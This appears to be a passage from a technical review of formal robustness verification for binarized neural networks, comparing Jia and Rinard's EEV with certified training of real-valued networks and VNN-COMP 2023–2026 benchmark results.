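According to the paper, ApproxMC3 finished about 80% of the cases on average, but the twelve percentages in its table average about 90%. The paper also reports that counting took 24 hours for an earlier BNN with about 50,000 weights and left many queries unsolved. The newer results are a striking improvement, but again the networks were different.

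The counter works on binarized inputs and gives each black-and-white pattern the same weight. But many grey-level changes can produce one pattern, while another may need an unlikely combination of changes. A share of 0.05 therefore does not mean that a random grey-level change fools the network 5% of the time.

Counting speed also depends on the solver. Yang and colleagues reported a 218-fold speedup for certified counting when the counter read neuron constraints directly instead of as clauses. Their networks were dense, so nobody yet knows how much sparse training would add. Narodytska and colleagues knew of no efficient approximate counter for integer programs, so they could not repeat the counting experiment with CPLEX.

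### Objections about scale and accuracy

Reviewers of Jia and Rinard's paper raised two objections that the published results do not resolve. One reviewer objected that CIFAR-10 images are small, at 32 × 32 pixels. According to that reviewer, Jia and Rinard acknowledged this in their reply but suggested no way to scale further. The other objection was that BNNs were less accurate than real-valued networks, sometimes significantly. The reviewer who raised it suggested using larger BNNs, which might be closer in accuracy and still faster to verify.

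Moving from conv-small to conv-large made EEV 5 to 8 times slower in total and raised verifiable accuracy by 2 to 11 points. On CIFAR-10, however, natural accuracy rose by less than a point at ε = 2/255 and fell by almost three points at ε = 8/255. Jia and Rinard applied the threshold penalty only to conv-large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The penalty may have cancelled the gain in natural accuracy that a larger network would otherwise bring.

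A BNN that took 100 times as long to verify as conv-large would still need only about 18 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, less than the real-valued conv-small network took, which leaves room for larger BNNs. But solving time may not grow in proportion to size. Conv-large was mostly intractable on MNIST until the threshold penalty made it easy to verify, and a larger network might need a stronger penalty, which would reduce accuracy further.

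As another extension, the meta-review of Jia and Rinard's paper suggests replacing the yes-or-no query with an optimization problem that finds the largest ε at which an image is still robust. This would show how close each failing image came to passing, which accuracy at two fixed bounds cannot show.

### Real-valued networks in 2026

Researchers still use EEV's test settings, so newer results are directly comparable with its results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, for example, evaluates its networks on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 8/255.

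De Palma's method shows how certified training has changed. It computes the correct class's lead over each wrong class under a PGD attack, as well as the minimum lead that interval bounds guarantee, and trains on a weighted average of the two. Putting all the weight on the attack gives adversarial training, while putting it all on the bounds makes the network easy to certify but less accurate. De Palma adds a second loss term that pulls the network's last hidden layer toward that of a teacher network, which has the same architecture but is trained only on attacks.

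Verification then uses branch and bound. If the bounds do not settle a query, the verifier typically splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases and computes tighter bounds for each. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for similar networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Teams in this annual competition run their verifiers on shared benchmarks. One benchmark contains networks from recent certified training, which the organizers describe as state of the art. The figures below are for α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network.

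| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Natural accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEV, conv-large | 2/255 | 47.35% | 30.49% |
| De Palma, CNN-7 | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| VNN-COMP 2026, CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| VNN-COMP 2026, wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| EEV, conv-large | 8/255 | 35.00% | 22.55% |
| De Palma, CNN-7 | 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| VNN-COMP 2026, CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
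| VNN-COMP 2026, wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% |

At both bounds, the competition's CNN-7 is provably robust on a larger share of images than EEV's conv-large classifies correctly without any attack. The BNN appeared to lead at ε = 8/255 in 2020 but now trails by 13 points. Because the architectures and training methods also differ, the gap does not measure the effect of binarization alone. Researchers have spent six years working on certified training for real-valued networks, with no comparable effort on BNNs.

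EEV is still much faster than α,β-CROWN, which timed out on 658 of 10,000 queries for CNN-7 at ε = 2/255. Averaged over all queries, these timeouts alone took about 66 seconds per image, compared with 0.175 seconds for EEV. At 8/255, timeouts took about 13 seconds per image, compared with 0.178 for EEV. On the wide CNN-7, 14.33% of the queries at 2/255 timed out, which may be why a smaller share of images was proved robust than on the narrower network, despite the wide network's higher natural accuracy. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress in certified training.

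Real-valued networks also lose accuracy when they are trained to be verifiable. De Palma's teacher for ε = 2/255 had 88.23% natural accuracy, but the verifier proved only 1.2% of the first 500 test images robust. The network trained with the teacher's help had 81.55% natural accuracy, and the verifier proved 64.4% of the same images robust. At 8/255, natural accuracy fell much more, from 78.16% to 55.13%, while the share of images proved robust rose from 0% to 35.8%.

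BNNs that run by counting keep one advantage that does not depend on speed, because rounding errors cannot affect whether a counterexample is valid. In 2026 the competition's organizers had to revise their rules because these errors can make a counterexample valid in one program and invalid in another. They now check each counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the outputs there violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer runs the network.

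### Larger binarized networks

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) also describes a more practical BNN benchmark, which Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed. Its networks sort German traffic signs into 43 classes, using photographs that vary in perspective, shade, color and lighting. Eraşcu and Postovan also tested their networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, although only 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese classes overlap with the German ones.

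When Jia and Rinard published EEV, they wrote that existing verifiers for real-valued networks could not handle the sign function. That had changed by 2023, when four of the seven tools in that year's competition produced results on the traffic-sign networks, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) shows that the benchmark was still in use two years later. The 2025 competition also included a real-valued image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 50 times the number of weights in conv-large.

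The traffic-sign networks would be a good test of whether EEV's methods work beyond MNIST and CIFAR-10. Running MiniSatCS on the existing networks would show how much the solver helps without retraining. Retraining them with BinMask and the threshold penalty would show how much faster verification becomes, and how much accuracy the networks lose, on a task with 43 classes.
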